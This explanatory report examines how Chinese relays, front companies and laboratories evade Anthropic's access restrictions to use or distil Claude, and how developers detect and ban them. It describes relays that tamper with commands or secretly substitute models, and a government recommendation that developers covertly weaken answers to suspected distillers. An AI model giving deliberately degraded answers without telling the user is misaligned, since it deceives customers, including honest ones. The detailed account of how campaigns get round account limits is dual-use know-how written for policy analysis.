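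In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made most suppliers' models available on Bedrock without any extra step, but kept a one-time form for Anthropic's (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). The form in AWS documentation has fields for the company's name, website, industry, intended users and planned uses, but not for its owner. According to AWS, access begins as soon as the customer submits the form, and one submission can cover every account in an organisation. Amazon doesn't require the form on one of Bedrock's two connection points. Any serious check of ownership therefore has to happen after the customer has started using Claude.

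A customer can do a lot in that time. Anthropic's guide to Bedrock says that customers can request up to 500,000 output tokens a minute without further approval from Anthropic. Take the earlier example of a laboratory that wants 50,000 repaired programs to train on, and suppose each answer is 2,000 tokens long. At that rate the laboratory would need

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{500{,}000} = 200 \text{ minutes},$$

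or a little over three hours. Amazon could refuse the higher limit or notice the traffic, but Anthropic would not have to approve it.

Amazon also offers Claude Platform on AWS, a service where Anthropic processes requests outside Amazon's systems. AWS says that customers of this service give Anthropic their organisation's name, type, country and intended use.

| Where the customer buys Claude | What the customer declares | What Anthropic can see |
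|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Legal name, country, industry | Identifiers, usage and billing data, and flagged content |
| Amazon Bedrock | Company name, website, industry, intended users, planned uses (where Amazon requires the form) | No access to the infrastructure that runs the model |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Organisation name, type, country, intended use | Prompts and answers, which Anthropic processes itself |

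Anthropic says its partners help it find and ban accounts, but its July statement did not specify what they must check. The partners also have a reason not to check closely, because a cloud company loses a sale when it turns away a Chinese-owned customer, while admitting one by mistake breaches Anthropic's terms but reportedly not US law. Anthropic also earns money from these customers, but it has staked its reputation on refusing them.

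### Front companies and smuggled chips

A barred company could also use a front company with no shareholder in China. The reports on Ant and ByteDance describe no such case, but prosecutors have documented several involving advanced AI chips, which exporters need a licence to send to China.

In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to the indictment, they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled a property deal despite its name. Two of the defendants, including a US citizen living in Tampa, controlled the company. The group allegedly exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips through third countries between October 2024 and January 2025.

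According to the indictment, the conspiracy began in September 2023, about 26 months before the charges. Investigators learned of it before the charges and disrupted two later shipments, but the 400 chips had already been shipped.

Anthropic's majority test would not have caught a company like this, because no company headquartered in China owned it. The control test might have, but only if someone had discovered who the owners were working for. The more visible clue was that a property company wanted hundreds of AI chips. A model developer that can see its customers' requests can look for similar mismatches, such as a small estate agency sending millions of programming questions, but on Bedrock, Amazon would have to do this.

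The comparison with chips has limits. Customs officers can stop a chip at a border, but Carlini pointed out that access to a model doesn't have to cross one. A front company can pass on Claude's answers without shipping anything. However, Anthropic can close an account as soon as it learns who is behind it, whereas a chip seller usually can't switch off a chip after delivery. Closing the account ends access to Claude as a coding assistant, but a laboratory that has already collected answers for training keeps them.

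The investigators in Florida could also demand bank records, a power no AI company has, and they alleged that the group had received more than $3.8 million in wire transfers from China. Anthropic can ask a customer for documents and close the account if the customer refuses, but it can't compel the customer's bank to show where the money came from.

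## How large is the resale market, and why does it survive bans?

A customer in China who has no subsidiary in Singapore can buy access through a relay, a reseller's server that pools many accounts. Chinese developers call these servers transfer stations. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and sends requests to the relay, which forwards each one through one of its accounts and returns the answer. The model's developer sees only an account and an internet address outside China.

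*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, May 2026) gives the most detailed description of this market. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, relied on desk research, public discussions among Chinese developers and informal conversations, so her account is stronger on how the market works than on its size. She acknowledges using Claude from mainland China herself.

### Who does what

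The resale chain begins with traders who sell the means to open and pay for accounts, and suppliers who use them to acquire accounts in bulk. Relay operators buy the accounts, run the server, take payment, spread requests across the accounts and replace any that the developer closes. Their customers include programmers, professors, students, hobbyists, companies that route internal work through a relay, and businesses that build Claude into their own products. Some customers buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals on the shopping site Taobao.

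Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain and that most participants own only one or two links. The links have little in common, since acquiring thousands of accounts takes contacts in grey markets, while running a relay takes programming and customer service. China also requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Most small relays skip this without punishment, but Qian writes that a bigger business is more dangerous to run. A firm that owned every link would be easier for the authorities to notice and would lose more if they closed it.

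Most of these customers want to write software, not build a rival model. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for generating code and were eager to try each new version. They could download a Chinese open-weight model for free, so their willingness to pay a reseller suggests that working programmers value a lead of a few months, though they pay far less than the official price.

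### How a dollar of Claude sells for one yuan

Relays usually charge 1 yuan for usage that costs $1 at official rates. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the customer pays 14 cents, an 86% discount. Qian also found prices at 10% of the official rate and mentions others at 5%.

Subscription sharing explains part of the discount. Anthropic charges API customers for every token but charges subscribers a flat fee, and a $200 monthly plan allows far more usage than $200 would buy through the API. A relay can divide one such plan among many customers. If it sells usage at a fraction $p$ of the official API price, it recovers the fee once its customers have used

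$$\frac{\$200}{p}$$

worth of tokens at API prices. That comes to about $1,430 a month when $p$ is 14%, and $4,000 when $p$ is 5%. A relay that gets more than this out of each plan can profit without stealing anything, although it breaks Anthropic's ban on unapproved resale.

Suppliers also collect trial credit, resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Some buy accounts with stolen or fraudulent cards, which makes the usage almost free for the relay. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from card fraud.

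A relay can also sell access to one model and secretly use a cheaper one. Suppose a customer pays 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude Opus, an expensive model, and the relay gets the answer from an open-weight model for 3 cents. The relay labels the answer as Opus and keeps 11 cents. Customers may suspect this when a hard task goes badly, but they can't easily prove it.

Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 resale services and found widespread model substitution, Qian reports. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical test, while Google's official API scored 83.82%. That gap is too large to attribute to chance variation between runs, but the scores don't identify the model that answered, and one model's result on one test doesn't show how often resale services cheat.

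Substitution also complicates distillation, because a laboratory that buys answers from a relay to train its own model may be copying a weaker model than the one it ordered.

Relays can also raise a customer's bill less visibly by switching the customer between accounts. Developers charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed and cached. After a switch, the new account can't use the old cache, so the customer pays the full rate for the same text again. If this doubles the cost of a job, a price of 14% is effectively 28%. Some of this waste is a side effect of rotating accounts, and some may be deliberate.

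### Do relays sell their customers' conversations?

Every prompt and answer passes through the relay, which can keep a copy. Records from coding tools are especially valuable for training because they contain real engineering problems, the steps taken to solve them, and solutions that a person has checked. In public discussions that Qian followed, several Chinese developers said that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers and that the logs bring in the real profit.

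Qian wrote in May that nobody had verified whether relay operators systematically collected and sold logs, or to whom. She did find collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but the source of the outputs was unclear.

In September, Anthropic accused the Chinese company SenseTime of buying users' conversations with Claude from a data dealer and using them for distillation, according to 안 (2026) in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* ("China's token grey market: US AI sold at 10% of list price"). The dealer had reportedly stored the conversations of people who used relays. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a report in The Hacker News, also mentions laboratories buying transcripts from resellers, but it describes the same disclosure by Anthropic, so it isn't independent evidence.

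안 treats the purchase of logs that Anthropic alleges as the missing proof that relays make up their losses by selling data. He discloses that he helps MiniMax, another company Anthropic has accused, enter the Korean market, so readers might have expected him to be more sceptical. If Anthropic is right, one purchase shows that a trade in logs exists, but not that most relays take part, so systematic sales remain unverified.

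Low prices don't prove that relays earn income from logs either. Qian argues that a relay needs this income to sell at 10% or 5% of the official rate. That may be true of a relay that pays for its accounts, but a relay could also offer those prices by sharing a subscription among many users, using stolen accounts, or serving a cheaper model than the one advertised.

If log sales are common, they weaken the ownership rule in a way that better customer checks can't fix. A laboratory could buy Claude's answers to thousands of real programmers without opening an account or sending a prompt.

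### Counting the relays

The largest count comes from Team Cymru, which sells intelligence about online threats and so gains business when customers worry about them. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data. The count later rose to more than 80,000, but this isn't a growth rate because the rise may reflect further searching as well as new relays.

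The 80,000 relays in this count are servers, and the number of sellers could be much smaller. One business can run several relays, and some relays may have very few users. Qian notes that some Chinese developers build their own because they don't trust commercial ones with their data. Relays also buy from each other, so a single request may pass through two or three of them.

The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (October 2026) put the number of resellers at between thousands and tens of thousands, according to 안. It describes an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, one occupant said, six of the roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gave only the upper part of the range, "tens of thousands", and left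 out that the figure for the building came from one person. Haidian is full of universities and technology companies, so the building is weak evidence about the rest of China.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resale services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. They also took conventional money, including through WeChat and Alipay. The survey didn't measure cryptocurrency's share of sales, which could be tiny if most customers of those 40 services pay through Alipay. The headline of 方 (2026), *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款* ("China's AI black market taps top US models by detours, with 40% of transactions paid in laundered cryptocurrency"), wrongly applies the 40% to transactions, though the article itself reports the figure correctly.

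Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects of links to China rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. It interprets this as a sign that buyers were trying to get the new capabilities quickly, but admits that it can't confirm the cause from its data. The rise could come from laboratories hurrying to distil a new model, or from programmers like those WIRED met, who wanted to try each release. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a reason to stress the part of the market it can trace. It also attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, when the AI companies impose it themselves.

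Qian noted that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026 and hinted that Chinese users were part of the reason. Chinese traffic routed through relays and VPNs in Singapore would inflate its figures, although the city also has many software companies. None of these figures measures the resale market's monetary value.

### Does a ratio of 58 to 1 point to distillation?

Team Cymru also saw 17 relays sending data directly to Anthropic's API. The relays uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers said that so much uploading could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't confirm distillation because they couldn't read the prompts or answers.

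Ordinary coding work can easily produce the same ratio. A model keeps no memory between API requests, so a coding tool normally resends the whole conversation each time, including the files it has read. Let the first request contain $C$ tokens of instructions and code. Each answer has $b$ tokens, and each later request adds the previous answer plus $a$ tokens of new material, such as error messages. Over $n$ requests, the ratio of tokens sent to tokens received is

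$$\frac{C + (a+b)\,\frac{n-1}{2}}{b}$$

In a modest session with $C = 20{,}000$, $a = 1{,}500$, $b = 500$ and $n = 10$, the tool sends 290,000 tokens and receives 5,000, a ratio of 58 to 1. The ratio rises in longer sessions, reaching 118 to 1 with 40 requests under the same assumptions.

A laboratory distilling a model can receive more text than it sends, or less. In the simplest form of distillation, it sends short questions and receives long answers. When it uses the model for grading, it sends a long text and gets back a short mark. The figures below are illustrative.

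| Use | Tokens sent | Tokens received | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problem, long worked answer for training | 500 | 2,000 | 1 to 4 |
| Coding session with ten requests | 290,000 | 5,000 | 58 to 1 |
| Grading one answer against a rubric | 3,000 | 50 | 60 to 1 |

Team Cymru measured the ratio in bytes. The ratio in tokens may have been higher than 58, because answers often arrive in many small pieces, each wrapped in extra data that makes the download larger than the text it carries. A ratio above 58 would still be normal for a long coding session.

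The measurement suggests that the simplest form of distillation isn't the main activity on those 17 relays. It can't distinguish coding from grading, or from a laboratory feeding existing conversations into Claude, which is one of the methods Anthropic described, according to The Hacker News. Ordinary programmers make up much of the known demand, so coding is the likelier explanation for most of the traffic, but a laboratory's requests could be mixed in.

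The 17 relays may not be typical. In one group of 304 relays on American servers, Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. If their ratio of uploads to downloads had matched that of the traffic to Anthropic, they would have downloaded only about 240 gigabytes. Their traffic probably included something other than long prompts with short answers, perhaps images or unrelated services on the same machines. Even if all 17 relays belonged to this group, the 81 gigabytes they sent to Anthropic would be only about 0.6% of what those addresses uploaded.

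### Why closing accounts doesn't close the market

Banning an account leaves the relay's customers, software and suppliers in place. According to Qian, a replacement relay can be running within hours, and 안 describes separate businesses that replace closed accounts within a day. The division of labour also helps the market survive, because an account supplier who loses one relay as a customer can sell to another, and a programmer whose relay disappears can switch just as easily.

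Suppose a relay pays $30 for an account that earns $10 a day after other costs, so the account pays for itself in three days. If the developer closes the account after 30 days, the relay has made $270. If the developer closes it after 15 days, the relay has still made $120, which is a good reason to buy another account. At that price, bans end the trade only if they come within three days or raise the cost of new accounts.

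Even then, the relay has plenty of room to charge more than 14% of the official price, because customers who can't lawfully buy Claude will pay up to whatever it is worth to them over a free open-weight model. Higher prices would drive away students and hobbyists first. A laboratory that expects to save months of research would probably keep paying, so bans could greatly shrink the market but hardly affect the buyers Anthropic worries about most.

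The servers are also widely scattered. Team Cymru found its first 10,867 relays on 457 networks. The largest hosting company had only about 11% of them, so the rest would have kept running if it had expelled every relay it carried. Almost all the relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer, but deleting the originals wouldn't delete other people's thousands of copies. The shared software may make relays easier to recognise, though. Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected AI companies.

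Chinese authorities have put little pressure on the sellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes resellers advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Qian judged that Beijing was not especially motivated to keep its developers away from American models, which help them work faster.

Qian found these prices in May, after Anthropic had introduced phone, payment and location checks and, in April, photo identification for some users. Chang reported that Anthropic stepped up detection again in July, but Team Cymru still saw heavy traffic in late August. The market survived, but it is harder to tell whether it shrank, because no comparable count exists from before July. IANS reports that resellers responded to tighter controls by setting up companies abroad to sign business contracts, which suggests that consumer accounts had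 at least become less convenient.

### Who gets hurt

A programmer who buys access through a relay may get a weaker model, and may also expose an employer's source code, passwords and plans to the relay's operator. Chinese developers have warned of fraud and blackmail based on leaked conversations. In June, China's Ministry of State Security also warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit trading in data, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

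A relay can also change an answer before passing it on. BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services*, a repost of a security study, lists nine cases of tampered commands, 17 key leaks and one theft of cryptocurrency among the 428 services. The researchers also set up decoy relays, where 401 of 440 sessions with OpenAI's coding tool Codex could run commands without asking the user. In a session like that, a single command altered by a malicious relay could delete the customer's files or send them to a stranger.

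Customers can't avoid the risk by finding an honest seller, because the seller may not know who else handles the requests. The same researchers ran their own relay and deliberately leaked a key to it. Within days, at least seven other relays were using the key to serve their customers, and the researchers could have read everything those customers sent through it.

The resale trade also harms people who never use AI. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, and the cardholder has to notice and dispute the charge. Qian reports that when a developer asks for proof of identity, agents recruit people in poorer countries to provide it. A criminal can later reuse the same face and documents to open a bank account or apply for a loan, and the person they belong to may be held responsible. Qian compares this with the trade in iris scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, in which people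 in Cambodia and Kenya had their eyes scanned and sellers charged under $30 for the scans. She documents that earlier trade better than the current one, and doesn't estimate how many people have lent or lost their identities to relays.

Relays make it hard for developers to tell who is behind a request. Anthropic looks for misuse partly by connecting suspicious conversations across accounts, but a relay may run 30 strangers' requests through one account and spread each person's requests over 30 accounts. Someone planning a biological attack could divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and send each through a different account. If Anthropic notices and closes an account, it also cuts off the 29 programmers sharing it, and they and the attacker all move to another relay. A relay built for Chinese programmers can also hide users in other countries.

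Qian argues that blocking access creates the demand that funds the resale market. If Anthropic sold directly to ordinary Chinese developers, it would know more about them, and relays would lose customers who only want a working account. But many customers would probably stay with relays, because Anthropic would charge them about seven times as much. Buyers in countries where Claude is legally on sale have the same reason to use a relay. Ending the region restriction would therefore remove one source of demand but not the discount, which depends on flat-rate subscriptions, fraud and substitution.

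## What do detection and account bans achieve against foreign laboratories?

Most people who reach Claude through a relay want help with programming, but some customers are laboratories training rival models. American developers try to detect these laboratories' traffic and close their accounts. The most detailed public record of this work comes from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses.

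### The three campaigns of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at using software tools and at agentic coding, in which a model plans and carries out programming work with little supervision. Moonshot sought a broader range of skills, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. DeepSeek's campaign was small and specialised. Besides collecting grades and written-out reasoning, its accounts asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents or party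 leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata (the information sent along with a request). It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

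The post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. A match with an employee's profile suggests that the employee used the account, but it doesn't show that the employer ordered it. Still, it is unlikely that a few MiniMax engineers generated 13 million exchanges as a private project.

Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a fast switch is easy, because a customer only has to change the model name in its API requests, but it shows that many of the accounts still worked when the new Claude model came out. If Anthropic was already watching them, it was learning how the campaign operated while MiniMax kept collecting answers.

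### Why one account looks normal

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives a surprisingly small number:

$$\frac{13{,}000{,}000 + 3{,}400{,}000 + 150{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 690$$

A programmer with a busy coding tool could easily send 690 requests in a few weeks. That figure is an average, and use varied between accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and most of the other accounts handled fewer than 690.

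Later disclosures also give dates, so readers can estimate a daily rate. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a 45-day campaign. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
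| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Z.ai, cleaning up collected reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

An account that sends six requests a day would not attract suspicion. A daily limit might catch the accounts in the last two rows, but the laboratory could respond by using more accounts. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500. The limit would also interrupt many honest programmers.

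### Linking accounts together

Developers therefore look for accounts that behave as a group. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested that software was dividing one stream of work among them. Near-identical prompts, like the data-analyst request described earlier, are another sign.

Combining signals matters because distillers are rare among a developer's customers. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 22,800 distillers and 49,880 innocent customers, so the innocent share is

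$$\frac{49{,}880}{49{,}880 + 22{,}800} \approx 69\%.$$

Now suppose the developer bans a flagged account only when it also shares a payment card with many other flagged accounts, which is true of 90% of the distillers and 1% of the innocent customers. The developer then bans 20,520 distillers and about 500 innocent customers, and the innocent share of banned customers falls to about 2%.

These figures are invented, and the second step works this well only if innocent customers' signals are unrelated to one another. On a relay they are closely related, because strangers share accounts, cards and internet addresses. Linking accounts can identify a relay without showing which of its customers is a laboratory. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

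Laboratories can also avoid repetitive prompts by sending genuine requests from their own customers, which look like ordinary work. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot returned Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so the software sending the requests would also have looked familiar.

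This practice also exposed the customers' data. Anthropic says the forwarded requests contained internal company documents and working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers had chosen a Chinese model and had no way to know that an American company was receiving their data.

In written testimony for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) wrote that American companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse have had "mixed success". She noted that companies have to balance those efforts against keeping their products easy to use. A developer could eliminate most false accounts by making every new customer wait a month for approval, but it would also lose many real customers.

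### The other accusations

Eleven days before Anthropic's February post, OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. OpenAI described this as an effort to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026).

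Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, which Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compared with Anthropic's 16 million. Even the smaller number is twice the 50,000 repaired programs in the earlier example of distillation, and a well-chosen set of that size could teach a model a narrow skill. A count of exchanges measures a campaign's size much better than it measures what the laboratory learned.

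Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter dated June 10 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate banking committee, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Anthropic called the campaign the largest distillation attack it knew of. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that Anthropic also called the campaign "brazen" in the letter because it took place just after the White House had promised to act against distillation.

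By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges, made between May and July. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in just 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. It also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them. The five totals come to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure, though some of that increase may reflect better detection.

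The shared relays also make the totals for individual laboratories less certain. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so each laboratory's total depends on Anthropic separating the traffic correctly.

### What the US agencies added

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made their own accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report lists the same companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

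According to the agencies, the companies reached the American models through developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators that strip out information about the user, and relays. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Their software could switch to another route when a developer blocked one, so after a ban from Anthropic's API, the next request might go through a cloud platform.

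The advisory is more specific than earlier government statements, but parts of it are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have the dates wrong, but much of the list can't explain how DeepSeek made the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and use without an account, so account bans could not have stopped Moonshot from using it.

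The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. The advisory also draws on what AI companies had already disclosed, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. It therefore adds less independent confirmation than a statement from three agencies might seem to, although they may have unpublished intelligence.

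The first recommendation to American developers is better detection. A developer can look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, or for individual subscriptions that handle as much work as a large company. These checks would miss Moonshot's accounts, at six requests a day each, unless the developer had already linked them.

The second measure is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. A developer could shorten the reasoning, reach a correct answer by a different path or vary the style to make the answers less useful for training. SecureWorld explains that the agencies want developers to do this secretly, because a laboratory that knew would move to another account. A laboratory knows at once when it has been banned, but it may waste weeks of time and computing power on weakened answers.

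Honest customers who secretly get slightly worse answers may never find out why, whereas a company that loses its account by mistake can at least complain. In the example with 10 million accounts, a developer that acted on the first signal alone would secretly weaken its service for nearly 50,000 innocent customers. The agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but developers would first have to identify those users. The laboratories are also looking for this kind of defence. The agencies say the laboratories check the quality of the answers they collect, and a laboratory that tests each repaired program would quickly notice if more of them failed.

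The third recommendation is that developers, cloud companies and aggregators share what they find.

### Why competitors hesitate to share

Suppose a laboratory uses one payment card for eight accounts, two at each of four developers. Each developer sees only two accounts on the card, which is unremarkable. If the developers shared their records, they would see all eight and could look more closely. The same applies to internet addresses and repeated prompts.

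American antitrust law makes companies cautious about such exchanges, because it restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition. Sharing a list of stolen cards is unlikely to harm competition, but sharing customers' names, usage or prices might. An agreement among four developers to turn away the same customer could look like a boycott. Agreeing to adopt the same ownership rule would probably be riskier than sharing signs of fraud, since the rule's purpose would be to refuse a class of customers. Each developer can more safely adopt such a rule by itself.

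Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow information sharing about distillation would probably survive a legal challenge. Courts would apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Because they do this case by case, a company's lawyers can't be sure of the outcome in advance, and a cautious lawyer will tell the security team to share less or wait. Some coordination has taken place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what members shared about distillation.

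The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance. The guidance would follow a 2014 statement in which the two agencies assured companies that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress turned that assurance into law in 2015. The article proposes the same sequence for AI, with a joint statement that the agencies could issue quickly, and then a law that protects companies if a later administration changes its mind.

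The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would create a confidential channel between developers and the government but does not address information sharing among developers. The next day, the White House promised in a memo to help companies coordinate, and Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust rules in its letter about Alibaba. But SecureWorld noted that when the security agencies recommended sharing in September, they did not say who would organise it or what legal protection companies would have.

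Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing them after an investigation is useful, but companies need to share faster when foreign laboratories replace accounts within days. By the time a lawyer has approved a list of 500 suspicious addresses, the foreign laboratory may have stopped using them.

### How the accused have answered

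The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and none of the three laboratories in Anthropic's February post had replied when TechInformed published its report. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which covers the June letter, reports that Alibaba had not yet answered a request from the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

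Beijing has answered for the accused companies in general terms. In April the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The ministry urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had disputed the specific claims about each firm. Their silence doesn't prove the claims, since companies facing possible sanctions have good reasons to say nothing.

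Tian Feng, formerly dean of a research institute at SenseTime, gave the fullest defence. He told Global Times that distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but complains that laboratories it refuses to serve used false accounts to distil its models. Tian's defence of the technique doesn't address that complaint. He also has an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic accused his former company less than three months later.

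Critics have also questioned Anthropic's right to complain. Fortune (2026) compared the February accusations with Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The comparison makes Anthropic look inconsistent about the use of other people's work, but it isn't evidence about whether MiniMax opened the accounts.

Anthropic's financial interest matters when judging its evidence, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked the government for help against Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well a company like Anthropic can defend its lead. Reporting a large number of attacks supports the case for government protection, but it also shows investors that competitors can copy the product. This weakens the company's incentive to exaggerate, at least if investors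 are paying attention.

### What happened after the bans

Anthropic's September report gives the clearest account of a large ban. Alibaba had two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and the first contained nearly 5,000. When Anthropic closed that pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to the second. Anthropic does not say how long the move took. If Alibaba lost two full days of traffic at its peak rate, it missed about 6 million exchanges, or 4% of its total for May to July.

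A large network can keep running through smaller bans even without spare accounts. Suppose 20,000 accounts each send 25 requests a day, and the developer closes half of them. The remaining 10,000 can do all the work by sending 50 requests a day each, which still looks normal. This gives the operator time to buy replacements. Networks like the one Anthropic found also spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single company can close all of them at once.

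The direct cost to a laboratory is modest. Replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $150,000 at $30 each, the price assumed earlier for a relay. Engineers also have to build and maintain the software that moves traffic between accounts, and the laboratory may collect weaker answers. These burdens could deter a university group but are unlikely to deter Alibaba.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. This makes sense against a network that easily replaces single accounts, because the developer can close many together. It also identifies the organisation responsible, so the developer can accuse it publicly and governments can penalise it. Alibaba's shares fell 4.8% in Hong Kong after Anthropic's accusation against it became public in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic,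 Shares Drop* (2026). The one-day fall may have had other causes, but if investors were reacting to the accusation, it cost Alibaba's shareholders far more than replacing banned accounts would have.

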